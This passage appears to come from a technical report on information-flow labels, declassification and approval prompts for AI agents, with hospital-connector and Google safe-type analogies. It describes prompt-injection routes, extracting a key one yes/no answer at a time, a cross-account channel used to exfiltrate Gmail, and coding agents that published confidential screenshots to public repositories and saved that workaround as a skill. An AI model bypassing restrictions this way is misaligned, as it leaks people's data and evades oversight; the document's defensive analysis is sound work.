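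Giving the salary file to a separate agent has much the same effect as reading it last. If that agent sends nothing to the agent that makes the other four calls, the loss is 1/5 whatever the order of the calls. Gregory and colleagues used a simulation to test how far this kind of arrangement can go. Their program generated random tasks, assigned the calls to simulated agents at random and counted how many calls ended up with the high label. The simulation used no language model, no policy blocked anything, and no agent chose its own next step.

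Five simulated agents passed results to one another through ten kinds of network, and most runs used 1,000 tasks of 20 calls each. In a mesh, every agent can contact every other directly. In a star, all messages go through a central agent, which picks up the high label from the first sensitive message it forwards and can then spread it to agents that never needed the sensitive data. A hierarchy of managers and a ring have the same problem to a lesser degree. With four sensitive calls out of 20, loss was higher than in an ideal network with exactly the links the task needed by about 5 percentage points in the star, about 4 in the hierarchy and about 3 in the ring. The mesh matched the ideal. The gaps grew as tasks got longer.

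Across the nine fixed networks, loss fell as density rose (rank correlation −0.96). Density is the share of possible direct links that a network has. But each link is also a channel that somebody has to monitor, and a mesh needs 10 links for five agents and 190 for 20.

Gregory and colleagues suggest a sparse random network as a compromise, because including each possible link with a probability of 30% gives 70% fewer links than a mesh on average. But the network they tested under this description had 70% of the possible links, so their test shows only that a network can lose about 30% of its links and still do fairly well.

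In tests with 5 to 20 agents, using more agents also reduced the loss, because each agent's separate context keeps some labels from spreading. The star, hierarchy and ring networks improved less than the ideal network, so the gap widened as the number of agents grew.

Putting the sensitive tools on a few agents reduced the loss in every network, compared with spreading them at random. A company could, for example, give one agent all the banking tools. This is easier than adding links, and it fits AppOmni's advice to keep powerful agents apart from harmless ones. The advantage of dense networks is harder to reconcile with that advice. In the simulation, more direct links meant that fewer agents handled data they didn't need, but at ServiceNow, where no labels travelled with the requests, open links between agents let the planted instruction reach a powerful one.

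The simulation's rules are stricter than those of some real systems. FIDES can keep a result in a variable so that the agent never takes on the result's label, but the simulated agents had no similar mechanism. They also treated every piece of data they received as if it carried everything the sender had seen. Real losses could be smaller, though nobody has measured them on real agents arranged in these ways.

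Even the ideal network had some loss, because a call that uses sensitive data is high-sensitivity wherever it runs. If the notice has to announce the new pay scale, it can't get a low label however the agents are arranged, so someone has to declassify the pay scale before the agent can post the notice.

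## Releasing restricted data on purpose

Declassification is the deliberate, controlled relaxation of a confidentiality label. For example, someone must declassify a confidential new pay scale before an agent can post a notice announcing it. The counterpart for integrity labels is endorsement, which marks untrusted data as trusted. Both create exceptions to the rules that labels enforce, and attackers will try to exploit them, so a system needs to limit how much data can be released this way or who can cause the release.

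### When the agent has to look

Some tasks need no exception while the agent is choosing its steps. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one fixed series of tool calls and one final response solves it, whatever the stored data contains. Let S(d) be the set of all such series that solve the task when the stored data is d. The task is data independent if

S(d₁) ∩ S(d₂) ∩ … ≠ ∅

across all the data that could be stored. Otherwise, it is data dependent.

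Suppose Alex asks an agent to summarise the latest three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The agent reads the emails, has an isolated model summarise them, and sends the result. These steps are the same whatever the emails say, so the task is data independent.

Suppose Alex asks the agent to check the three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to create a calendar event. The agent needs to call the calendar only if it finds a request, so no single series of calls works for every mailbox. In AgentDojo, only 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks are data dependent in this way, far lower shares than in banking and chat.

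In the calendar task, something in the emails has to influence the next step. SPA, the system that checks a complete plan in advance, applies a strict rule from Girrens and Wang's definition, under which every action inside a branch inherits the label of the data that determined the branch. If an untrusted email determines whether to create an event, the calendar call is also untrusted, and SPA rejects the plan if the calendar tool requires trusted input.

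### Answers in a fixed type

FIDES can let a small amount of information through instead. Costa and colleagues work through the calendar task as follows.

1. The agent requests the three emails, and the application hides them in a variable.
2. The agent asks an isolated model whether the variable contains a meeting request. It specifies that the answer must be true or false.
3. The application prevents the isolated model from generating anything else, and stores the answer in a new variable.
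4. The agent opens the new variable and sees only the word "true".
5. The agent has the isolated model extract the date, time and participants into another variable, which it doesn't open.
6. The agent passes that variable to the calendar tool.

The label on each answer records its type as well as its confidentiality and integrity. Types are ordered by how much information they can carry. A true-or-false answer carries the least, a choice from a fixed list can carry more, and free text can carry any amount. A policy can then let the agent create an event after seeing an untrusted true-or-false answer, but not after reading untrusted text.

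The word "true" is too short to contain a planted instruction, but it may be the wrong answer. An attacker can write an email that makes the isolated model answer "true". The attacker can also choose the date and the guests, since those details pass to the calendar without the same limit, so the calendar tool still needs a policy on who may be invited. Costa and colleagues left fixed types out of their AgentDojo experiments because most of the tasks didn't need them, so FIDES's results there don't show how well fixed types work.

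### How much a narrow answer can carry

The same method can protect confidential data. An isolated model might read a salary file and tell the agent only whether a salary is above a certain amount. An answer chosen from k possible values carries at most log₂(k) bits of information, which gives these limits:

| Type of answer | Possible values | Most it can carry | Answers needed to reveal a 256-bit key |
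|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit | 256 |
| Choice from a list of 16 | 16 | 4 bits | 64 |
| Choice from a list of 256 | 256 | 8 bits | 32 |
| Whole number from 0 to 65,535 | 65,536 | 16 bits | 16 |

Limiting how much each answer reveals protects a secret only if the total revealed across all answers is also limited. One yes-or-no answer reveals almost nothing about a 256-bit key, but an agent following a planted instruction could ask about each bit in turn and have the whole key after 256 questions. A four-digit PIN, which has 10,000 possible values, would take only 14 questions.

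FIDES's labels don't keep that total. When the agent combines two true-or-false answers, the combined label has the wider of the two types, which is still true-or-false, even after 256 answers. But Costa and colleagues say that a policy could examine the history of the agent's calls, so a company could write a policy that counts the answers.

In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) propose such a count for an agent system developed at Amazon, though they haven't implemented it. For each kind of restricted data, such as payroll, the system would keep one running total of the bytes of that kind the agent has read, and another of all the bytes it has sent out since it began to hold such data. The agent can't have leaked more than the smaller total. For example, an agent that has read 64 bytes of payroll data and then sent two 50-byte requests can have leaked at most 64 bytes. Data from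 a source that no rule mentions would count as restricted, so forgetting a rule wouldn't let data leave uncounted.

Eisenach and colleagues also describe how an agent can do useful work while releasing very few bits. Suppose one agent holds a patient's records and has no network access, and a second has network access but no records. The second agent finds 16 clinics and sends the first a numbered list. The first replies with a number, which reveals at most 4 bits about the patient, however many records it read to choose. The limit holds only if the second agent can understand the list without the private data. If the first agent writes any of the options itself, the full text of those options counts toward the amount released.

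Choosing a limit for the total is harder than enforcing it. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) tests a system that keeps private documents on the user's side and records in a ledger how much its answers could reveal to a cloud model. On one set of questions, a budget of 16 nats (about 23 bits) preserved much of the improvement in the answers. But that is enough to distinguish nearly nine million possibilities, far more than the one million possible six-digit codes. According to the paper, this budget is too loose to protect a short secret.

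Bits also don't measure harm. If the secret is whether someone has diabetes, a single yes-or-no answer gives away all of it.

### Releasing data only from a trusted context

A size limit doesn't help with the pay scale, because the notice has to contain the whole scale. Robust declassification, the idea behind FIDES's either-or setting, instead allows a release only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context.

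Microsoft published a policy of this kind for posting messages to a team channel. Before the agent posts, the client looks up the channel's members and removes everyone who may already read the text. That leaves the people who would gain access. The client then goes through these branches in order and stops at the first one that applies:

1. If the agent's context is trusted, allow the post.
2. If nobody would gain access, allow the post.
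3. If anyone would gain access, ask the user, and name those people.
4. Otherwise, deny the post.

Suppose the text may go to Alex and Priya, and the channel's members are Alex, Priya and Marco.

| What the agent has read | Channel members | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only trusted material | Alex, Priya, Marco | Allowed, and Marco sees the text |
| A stranger's web page as well | Alex, Priya | Allowed, since both may read it |
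| A stranger's web page as well | Alex, Priya, Marco | The client asks Alex whether to reveal the text to Marco |

The denial in the last branch is only a fallback, because the published condition for asking the user is that zero or more people would gain access, which is always true once the client has worked out the list. The policy also depends on the membership lookup being correct. If the lookup wrongly returned an empty list, nobody would appear to gain access, and the client would allow the post.

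A company that worries more about the model's own mistakes than about extra questions could delete the branch for trusted contexts. Alex would then have to approve the pay notice even if the agent had read nothing untrusted.

Shim and colleagues partly credit FLOWSEAL's low leakage to the narrow task of its checking model, which can answer only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". Although this answer is only one bit, a wrong "SAFE" releases the entire message.

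### Leaving out what made no difference

Sometimes an agent's output has a strict label only because of data that wasn't needed to produce it. For example, Alex's agent couldn't send Priya a thank-you note after reading Marco's email.

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, remove such labels by testing whether the model could have managed with less. Applied to the thank-you note, their method would work like this:

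1. The model writes the note with both emails in its context. The label is {Alex}.
2. The software tries the more permissive label {Alex, Priya}. Only documents that both of them may read can stay, so it leaves out Marco's email.
3. It measures how likely the model would be to write the same note from what remains. If the score drops by no more than a set tolerance, Marco's email wasn't needed.
4. The model writes the note again without Marco's email, and the new note gets the label {Alex, Priya}.

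The last step matters most for security because the model writes a new note without access to Marco's email, so the note can't quote it. If the software instead put the new label on the old note, any error in measuring influence could release something from the email.

The method found the exact label in at least 75% of cases on each of three datasets, which contained made-up personal details, news articles and agent conversations. In over 85% of cases from the agent conversations, its label was more permissive than that of a baseline in which the model predicted the label itself.

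Siddiqui and colleagues prove that their search finds every label that is as permissive as possible, but only if extra documents never make the model's answer worse. Some documents do make real models' answers worse, so in practice the search is a heuristic and can miss a better label. Rewriting also leaves a small leak. The software decides which documents to leave out by looking at an answer based on all of them, so the choice can reveal something about the restricted ones. An attacker who could trigger many such choices might combine what they reveal, much as with yes-or-no answers.

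*GIF* (2026) estimates how much an observer could learn about each part of the input from the output. An application could then require declassification only when the estimate exceeds a threshold. This avoids treating every input as equally influential, but someone has to set the threshold, and flows below it can still add up.

### Asking a person less often

When no automatic rule can justify a release, the remaining option is to ask someone, but people approve most requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users accept 97% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" eventually stop paying close attention.

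Anthropic's test gives better evidence, though the details come second-hand from Hyrax. Testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with that classifier, so it had an interest in the result. Still, the decline within a session suggests that asking less often would help, but it wouldn't be enough, because the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start.

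*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to ask the user only when necessary. Before each step, a screener estimates which parts of the conversation matter for it. The screener can be a second language model or a small neural network that uses attention scores, which indicate how strongly a model's output depends on each part of its input. RTBAS joins the labels of the relevant parts and blanks out everything with a label stricter than the result. It then checks the agent's next tool call against a policy and asks the user only if the call violates it. If the screener wrongly marks a private detail as irrelevant, the agent doesn't see it, so the mistake is more likely to spoil the task than to leak anything.

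Zhong and colleagues tested this on 37 privacy tasks they wrote themselves, which involved payments, flights and shopping. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Method | Tasks with an unnecessary question | Tasks where it should have asked but didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every call | 11 | 0 |
| Hide all private data and never ask | 0 | 19 |
| RTBAS with a language model as screener | 3 | 4 |
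| RTBAS with attention scores | 6 | 4 |

When RTBAS failed to ask the user, it typically hid data that the task needed, such as a card number for a flight booking. The agent completed about 40% of the tasks when the user refused every request, and 75% to 83% when the user approved them all.

On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policies. One injection succeeded because it was in text labeled as trusted. Without an attack, RTBAS completed 7 to 10 percentage points fewer tasks than an undefended agent, and it did far worse on the chat tasks, many of which involve acting on untrusted websites. It also roughly doubled the time and cost of the banking tasks. These tests used GPT-4o, so a current model might well make a better screener.

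Zhong and colleagues criticise Siddiqui and colleagues' earlier method for needing 16 to 64 extra model calls when there are four to six levels of labels. Their system, RTBAS, replaces those calls with a single screening pass, though the agent's model may still have to run twice.

### Measuring autonomy

Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an agent based on FIDES that must give a justification before opening a variable. This requirement is meant to reduce how often it asks for approval. They measure both the total number of approvals and the share of all tasks that an agent completes with at most k approvals each.

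Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes the first with no approvals, the second with one and the third with three, and it fails the fourth, for a total of four approvals. If k is the maximum number of approvals allowed per task, the agent completes 25% of the tasks at k = 0, 50% at k = 1 and 75% at k = 3. An ordinary completion rate would be 75% no matter how often the agent interrupted someone for approval.

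Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of text instead of approving each call based on it. For example, if an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls. But the agent will then also trust any instruction planted in the email, so the user has to read the whole email carefully. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the approval screen to future work.

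On AgentDojo tasks that depend on what the agent reads, Prudentia needed up to 2.5 times fewer approvals than FIDES. It also completed up to 25% more data-independent tasks without any approval, because it avoided opening variables unnecessarily.

The second benchmark, WASP, has agents use copies of GitLab, a code-hosting site, and the discussion site Reddit in a browser. Across four models and both sites, the results were as follows:

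| | Ordinary agent | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that diverted the agent | 14.6% to 61.1% | 0% |
| Average approvals per task | 1.0 to 3.65 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 25.0% to 72.9% | 50.0% to 85.4% |

WASP is an easy test for this design. Its user tasks are posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the agent never needs to read the hidden text to decide what to do. The ordinary agent needed so many approvals partly because it had to ask before every click or keystroke that could have consequences.

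The AgentDojo results are based on the assumption that a person approves every legitimate call and stops every attack, but Anthropic's testers fell far short of this. They therefore show how many questions Prudentia avoids asking, but not whether people answer the remaining questions better.

Prudentia lets the user endorse data but not declassify it. Kolluri and colleagues argue that whether to release private information depends too much on the situation to settle by relabelling the data, so the user should approve each call instead. If Alex approves posting the pay notice to the staff channel, the pay scale goes only there, whereas relabelling it as public would also let the agent include it in an email to a rival company.

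## How restricted interfaces hold up in use

People waiting for an approval may look for another way to do the task, and an agent may find one for them. Restricted interfaces for agents are too new to have much of a track record, but hospitals and web developers have used comparable ones for years.

### Medical tubes that don't fit together

A hospital patient may have a drip into a vein, a feeding tube into the stomach and a thin catheter carrying painkillers to the area around the spinal cord. For a long time all three could end in the same fitting, the Luer connector, so a syringe of liquid food could attach to the drip as easily as to the feeding tube. Food in a vein can cause a fatal infection or block an artery in the lungs. According to *User behavior during functional testing of the ventilator*, the medical literature already described problems with Luer connectors in 1968.

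Correct labels don't always prevent these mistakes. *Survey results reveal tubing misconnections are common and underreported*, from the American patient-safety organisation ECRI, describes a woman in labour who received an epidural painkiller through a vein. She had seizures and stopped breathing, and an anaesthesiologist found the cause by reading the label on the infusion. She and her baby recovered.

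Training has limits. In *Inadvertent intravenous administration of maternal breast milk in a six-week-old infant*, staff had taught a mother to feed her son through a tube in his nose, but she injected 5 ml of breast milk into his vein by mistake. He recovered. *Inadvertent Epidural and Intravenous Line Swap* reports that a patient on an ordinary ward swapped his own lines, which staff training would not have prevented.

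In 2010, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) introduced the ISO 80369 series of standards, which gives each medical use its own connector. The feeding connector, sold as ENFit, doesn't attach to a Luer connector. Neither does NRFit, the connector for drugs given near the spinal cord or other nerves, which is 20% smaller in diameter than a Luer connector. If a nurse picks up the wrong syringe, the connector's shape keeps it from attaching, whether or not anyone has read the label.

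ECRI summarises three reviews of published cases:

| Line involved | Cases covered | Number of cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | Up to 2010 | 116 | 21 |
| Feeding | Since that review | 96 | 4% of cases |
| Near the spinal cord | 1999 to 2019 | 133 | 26 |

These numbers show that misconnections can kill, but not how often they happen, because they include only cases that somebody wrote up and nobody knows how many connections staff made correctly over the same years. A survey of 261 clinicians in 2023 and 2024 suggests that many cases go unpublished. Of those who responded, 47% knew of a misconnection or a near miss at their organisation. In 79% of the incidents, nobody had told an outside body, or the respondent didn't know whether anyone had. However, the survey came from advisers working with GEDSA, the trade association for the connectors' suppliers, and clinicians who had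 seen a misconnection were probably more likely to answer.

There is even less evidence on how much harm the new connectors have prevented. Ireland's health service (HSE) examined 20 incidents in which staff connected a drug to the wrong line, and its *Implementation of NRFit* concludes that NRFit might have prevented seven. *Critical incidents in acute pain management*, a German analysis of incident reports, also concludes that separate connectors would have prevented many of the cases it covers. In KFF Health News' *Promising Greater Safety, A Tiny Widget Creates Chaos For Tube Feeders*, however, critics of ENFit say it wouldn't have prevented any of 23 feeding-tube misconnections reported to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2005 and 2016.

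Harding (2025), in *ENFit Transition for Enteral Management in an Acute Care Setting*, describes a 525-bed hospital that raised its use of ENFit from 40% to 100% and then had no reported misconnections. This is encouraging, but misconnections are rare enough that one hospital might have had none anyway. It's much harder to measure how many patients these connectors have saved than to verify that two of them don't fit together, and no controlled comparison seems to exist.

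The connectors also fit regardless of which drug is in the syringe. *Refractory Status Epilepticus Following Erroneous Intrathecal Injection of Tranexamic Acid* recommends NRFit after a patient was given the wrong drug in the fluid around the spinal cord, but warns that it may not help when someone picks up the wrong vial. The wrong drug then goes through the correct connector to the correct place, much as the customer's record went out in a valid calendar invitation.

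### Adaptors, empty shelves and blended food

Hospitals have been slow to switch. In 2018, GEDSA's own survey found that 28% of American hospitals had moved to ENFit. By 2024, GEDSA put adoption at over 60% in the United States, about 80% in Australia and New Zealand, and nearly 100% in Europe. NRFit is further behind in some countries. The first American hospital switched to it only in July 2024, and 53% of the clinicians in the survey had never heard of it, though GEDSA estimated that Japan had converted completely.

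ECRI's *Take action to prevent tubing misconnections* says that even in hospitals committed to the new ENFit connectors, staff use ENFit syringes inconsistently because the syringes aren't always in stock.

Hospitals can also bypass the restriction with adaptors, small plastic pieces that connect old feeding tubes to ENFit equipment. Harding says this raises the risk of giving a medicine by the wrong route. An ECRI notice repeats the FDA's advice not to modify or adapt the devices, because doing so may defeat their safety system.

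Some patients have good reasons to resist ENFit, the new standard for feeding tube connectors, and some families began hoarding the old equipment. Rachel Glenn, a mother in Arkansas, told KFF Health News that her four-year-old son vomited several times a day on commercial formula and stopped when she began feeding him blended food through his tube. When the family tried an ENFit syringe, the food barely moved. The new standard sets the opening at 2.9 mm. *Technical considerations for medical device manufacturers when designing gastrostomy tubes* explains that many of the older funnel-shaped connectors are at least 5 mm wide, and that they accept fittings of several sizes, which is how misconnections happen.

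Small doses were also a problem because liquid could collect in the tip of an ENFit syringe. One study that KFF Health News cites found the syringes delivered the wrong dose about a fifth of the time. Children's Hospital Association's *Potential for an Event Related to Patients Receiving Liquid Medications* warned that doses could vary by 0.15 to 0.2 ml, which is 30% to 40% of the dose for a baby who needs 0.5 ml of morphine. ECRI's *Patient access to appropriately sized oral enteral medication syringes is needed* describes a patient who nearly received 6 ml of a medicine instead of 0.6 ml, partly because the pharmacy didn't carry the 1 ml ENFit syringe and supplied a 10 ml one.

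Companies on both sides of this argument had money at stake. GEDSA's members sell the new connectors, and Becton Dickinson, a large syringe maker that left the association over dosing safety, was developing a rival design. But hospitals can test the complaints about flow and dosing themselves, and a connector that prevents one error while causing another may not be worth using for every patient.

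The National Health Service (NHS) in England ordered hospitals to use NRFit connectors for spinal and epidural procedures and nerve blocks by 31 January 2025. Before the deadline, British specialists objected to the change for children having caudal anaesthesia, an injection near the base of the spine given to about 20,000 children a year in the United Kingdom. APAGBI's *The use of NRFit™ needles for caudal anaesthesia*, a statement from two anaesthetists' associations, says that 88% of practitioners in a 2021 survey used a soft tube for this procedure. No manufacturer made one with an NRFit connector. The available NRFit needles were rigid, and switching to them might have caused more injuries than it prevented.

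NHS England's *National Patient Safety Alert* lets a hospital keep the old connector for a procedure like this, under several conditions. The hospital has to:

- tell the NHS's supplier or the manufacturers that it needs an NRFit version;
- assess the risk and take other precautions where appropriate;
- put the procedure on its risk register and check every year whether a suitable product has appeared;
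- have a committee that reports to its board sign off the exception.

The exception therefore has an owner and a date when somebody must look at it again, and it tells manufacturers which product is missing.

### Safe types at Google

Web developers had a similar problem with text. A browser displays some of the text in a web page and runs some of it as code. In cross-site scripting, a site inserts a visitor's comment into a page unchanged, and if the comment contains code, the browser of anyone who opens the page may run it. In SQL injection, a visitor's text changes a database command. For years the usual advice was to clean up each piece of text before using it, but this fails if a developer forgets even once.

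Google's engineers developed an approach called safe coding, which changes the functions so that forgetting produces an error. The function that inserts content into a page no longer accepts an ordinary string. It accepts only a value of a special type, such as `SafeHtml`, and developers normally get one from library functions that neutralise anything dangerous. In simplified form:

```
page.show(comment)            rejected, comment is an ordinary string
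page.show(escape(comment))    accepted, escape returns SafeHtml
```

Similarly, database functions accept a command only if a programmer wrote its text in the source code. The visitor's values go in separately, and the database treats them only as data. TACIT's `Classified` wrapper also uses types, but to keep secrets in.

Some programs legitimately need to show content that the library can't verify, such as a page prepared by another trusted system. For these, Google has conversion functions that mark a string as safe without checking it. A security reviewer has to approve each new use of these functions. Reviewers can concentrate on a small number of conversions instead of searching millions of lines of code for a missing clean-up step.

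Google's engineers have reported that cross-site scripting became rare in the applications that switched. This is the company's own before-and-after evidence, and the applications also changed in other ways over the same years. It is still stronger than the hospital evidence, because people constantly look for these flaws and Google pays outsiders who find them. Unlike most companies, Google controls the libraries and build tools its developers use, so it could ban the old functions as well as offer new ones, and make the safe version about as convenient as the one it replaced.

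### Three ways agents got round a restriction

A company that connects agents to tools usually controls much less than that. Glow's *PixelLeak*, published on 29 September 2026, reports that coding agents had put more than 13,000 internal images in over 900 public GitHub repositories. The developers who ran the agents worked at more than 300 organisations, including a leading AI company.

The cases Glow investigated involved no attacker. Each began when a developer asked an agent to show that a visual change to software had worked. Reviewers want to see pictures from before and after such a change. GitHub let people attach images to a pull request in a web browser, but coding agents generally work from the command line, where GitHub's official tool couldn't attach them. Some agents got around this by creating a public repository, putting the pictures there and linking to them.

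At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, an agent posted images of a utility company's billing records from a developer's laptop to the developer's personal GitHub account. The manufacturer's security team didn't notice because it could monitor only the company's own GitHub organisation. In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username.

Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Opus 5 and a private test project, a version of Minesweeper. The agent's reasoning was sensible but incomplete. Reviewers had to be able to see the images, the project could contain only its one web page, and GitHub couldn't display images from a private repository in a change's description. A new public repository met all these requirements. The agent apparently didn't consider whether the images were confidential.

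The workaround then spread. Within a week, more than a dozen agents at one software vendor had saved it as a skill to use on every development task. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with descriptions of features weeks or months from release. At about a third of the affected organisations, developers had used gitshot, a free tool that publishes screenshots for reviews. At several large ones, the agent had found the tool.

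Glow sells security software for employees' computers, where these leaks began, so it benefits if companies worry about them. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026) points out that Glow hasn't published how it found or counted the images, which makes the total hard to check. Glow also hasn't said whether any outsider took them. But the command-line tool clearly lacked a way to attach images directly, because GitHub (2026) added one on 1 September. Agents with write access can now use it, except on GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run on their own machines. It was already technically possible to avoid public hosting, because Agendrix's *gh-attach* extension uploads images so that only people who can see the repository can see them.

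TechRadar's *I leaked secrets* describes another case, in which an employee wanted an AI assistant to fetch information from Confluence, a service where companies keep internal documents. The company's MCP connection appeared to block those pages, so the employee asked whether a personal API token, a key that lets software use the employee's own account, would work instead. The assistant said it would. The restriction applied only to the MCP connection, so Confluence still accepted the employee's token.

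The report came from NordLayer, which sells a product called AI Scout that monitors how employees use AI, according to TechRadar's *What companies are facing today is an AI zoo*. The report is one anecdote about an unnamed company, and it isn't clear whether anyone blocked the pages on purpose. The person proposed the workaround, so this isn't an example of an agent evading a rule by itself. Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer said that "security controls only ever cover the cases someone foresaw". That is fair here, although a company can foresee that employees will create tokens.

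The remaining case did involve an attacker. ChatGPT runs code in containers, and OpenAI had isolated each account's containers from those of other accounts and from the internet. The containers still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them all reach one internal package service. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, the security company Check Point found that containers could also attach notes to items in that service, and that other accounts' containers could read those notes.

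This gave an attacker a place to leave instructions and collect results, but the attacker still had to get a planted prompt or a shared conversation in front of the victim. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT then fetched email from the victim's connected Gmail account and delivered it to the attacker's session while answering an ordinary question. OpenAI has closed this route. Check Point warns that other companies' products may have similar ones. It sells the kind of protection it recommends, but OpenAI could confirm that the channel existed.

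### Covering every route

A restriction protects data only if every route from that data to a forbidden destination passes through it. It must also leave a permitted route good enough for the work. The screenshots leaked because neither condition held. Reviewers couldn't see images by the private route, and nothing stopped the agent from creating a public one. OpenAI's package service seems to have done its permitted job well, but it also carried messages nobody intended it to carry.

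How much each of the two conditions matters depends on who is looking for a way around the restrictions. An agent that only wants to finish a task will generally use a convenient permitted route, so GitHub's new attachment feature may well prevent most leaks like the ones Glow found without blocking anything. Convenience makes no difference to an attacker, who could still plant an instruction for an agent to publish a screenshot. Only a limit on the public route would stop the agent from publishing it.

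Starting from the list of tools can lead to overestimating coverage. In the screenshot cases, labels and policies on every tool of GitHub's MCP server wouldn't have applied, because the agents were using the command line. A better check starts from the private data, then identifies which programs can read it and what else those programs can reach. That includes outside commands that TACIT's type checker can't examine, and infrastructure services that people wouldn't usually think of as messaging tools, such as OpenAI's package service.

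Old credentials also need to be removed from places the agent can read. NordLayer described a second incident, in which a company's project instructions directed an agent to a configuration file for an access token. The file also held production passwords and a token for the personnel system, and the agent sent the whole file to an outside AI service in 10 sessions over three weeks. When a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the agent read all the computer's environment variables instead. A credential broker would have achieved little here unless someone also removed the file and the variables.

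A limit is usually most reliable at a point that every route passes through. For Confluence, that would be the service's own permissions, since they apply to both the MCP connection and the personal token. For the screenshots, it could be the credential. An agent whose GitHub token worked only for the private repository couldn't have created a public one, provided it couldn't also find the developer's ordinary login. But the agent might then have had no way to show its work to the reviewers, and the developer might have given it the ordinary login for that reason.

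The quality of the permitted route is partly a security matter. Glow advises security teams to configure agents so that they can't work unattended, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026). This might have caught some of the uploads, but it adds approval prompts, and people approve almost all of those. NordLayer's case led to a more useful recommendation, that companies should provide approved ways to reach what employees need instead of only blocking unapproved ones.

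The NHS and Google both show how to allow and track exceptions when no approved method exists yet. A developer could ask for permission to host screenshots outside the private repository, and a reviewer could choose a location, record the reason and set a date to check whether GitHub had added the missing feature. The agents at the software vendor made the same exception without telling anyone, then saved it as a skill, so it became their normal practice.

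### Where the medical comparison stops working

Hospital staff can get around an incompatible connector with an adaptor, but someone has to manufacture the adaptor first, and it joins only one pair of tubes at a time. An AI agent can get around a software restriction by creating a repository, token or script within seconds, and other agents can copy the method the same day. A hospital can also check its cupboards for Luer syringes, but a company can't list every connection its agents might make, because some don't exist until an agent writes them. So while a physical connector only needs a shape that doesn't fit the wrong tubes, a software restriction has to block every connection that isn't on an approved list.

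Copying makes errors harder to undo. A drug injected into the wrong vein is used up and harms one patient, whereas a screenshot on a public page can be copied to any number of people. Glow advises companies to remove exposed images, ask anyone who has a copy to delete it, and replace any credentials legible in them. Companies can't replace other exposed data, such as a customer's billing history.

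The shape of a feeding-tube connector is nearly enough to prevent a wrong connection. No ordinary treatment calls for liquid food in a vein, so the connector can be made not to fit any intravenous line. Text is harder to restrict because its correct destination varies, and an email tool that can send the sales figures to Priya can also send them to Marco. An interface can be as simple as the connector only where a company can keep a whole category of data away from a whole category of destinations, for example by giving the payroll agent no outgoing mail at all.

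Restricted interfaces can reach users faster in software than in hardware. Hospitals had to buy and test new syringes, train staff and keep every ward supplied, and many are still converting more than a decade after the first standard. GitHub released its attachment feature to users on all its plans in one day. But companies that run Enterprise Server on their own machines are still waiting for it, and their agents have no official way to attach a screenshot from the command line.
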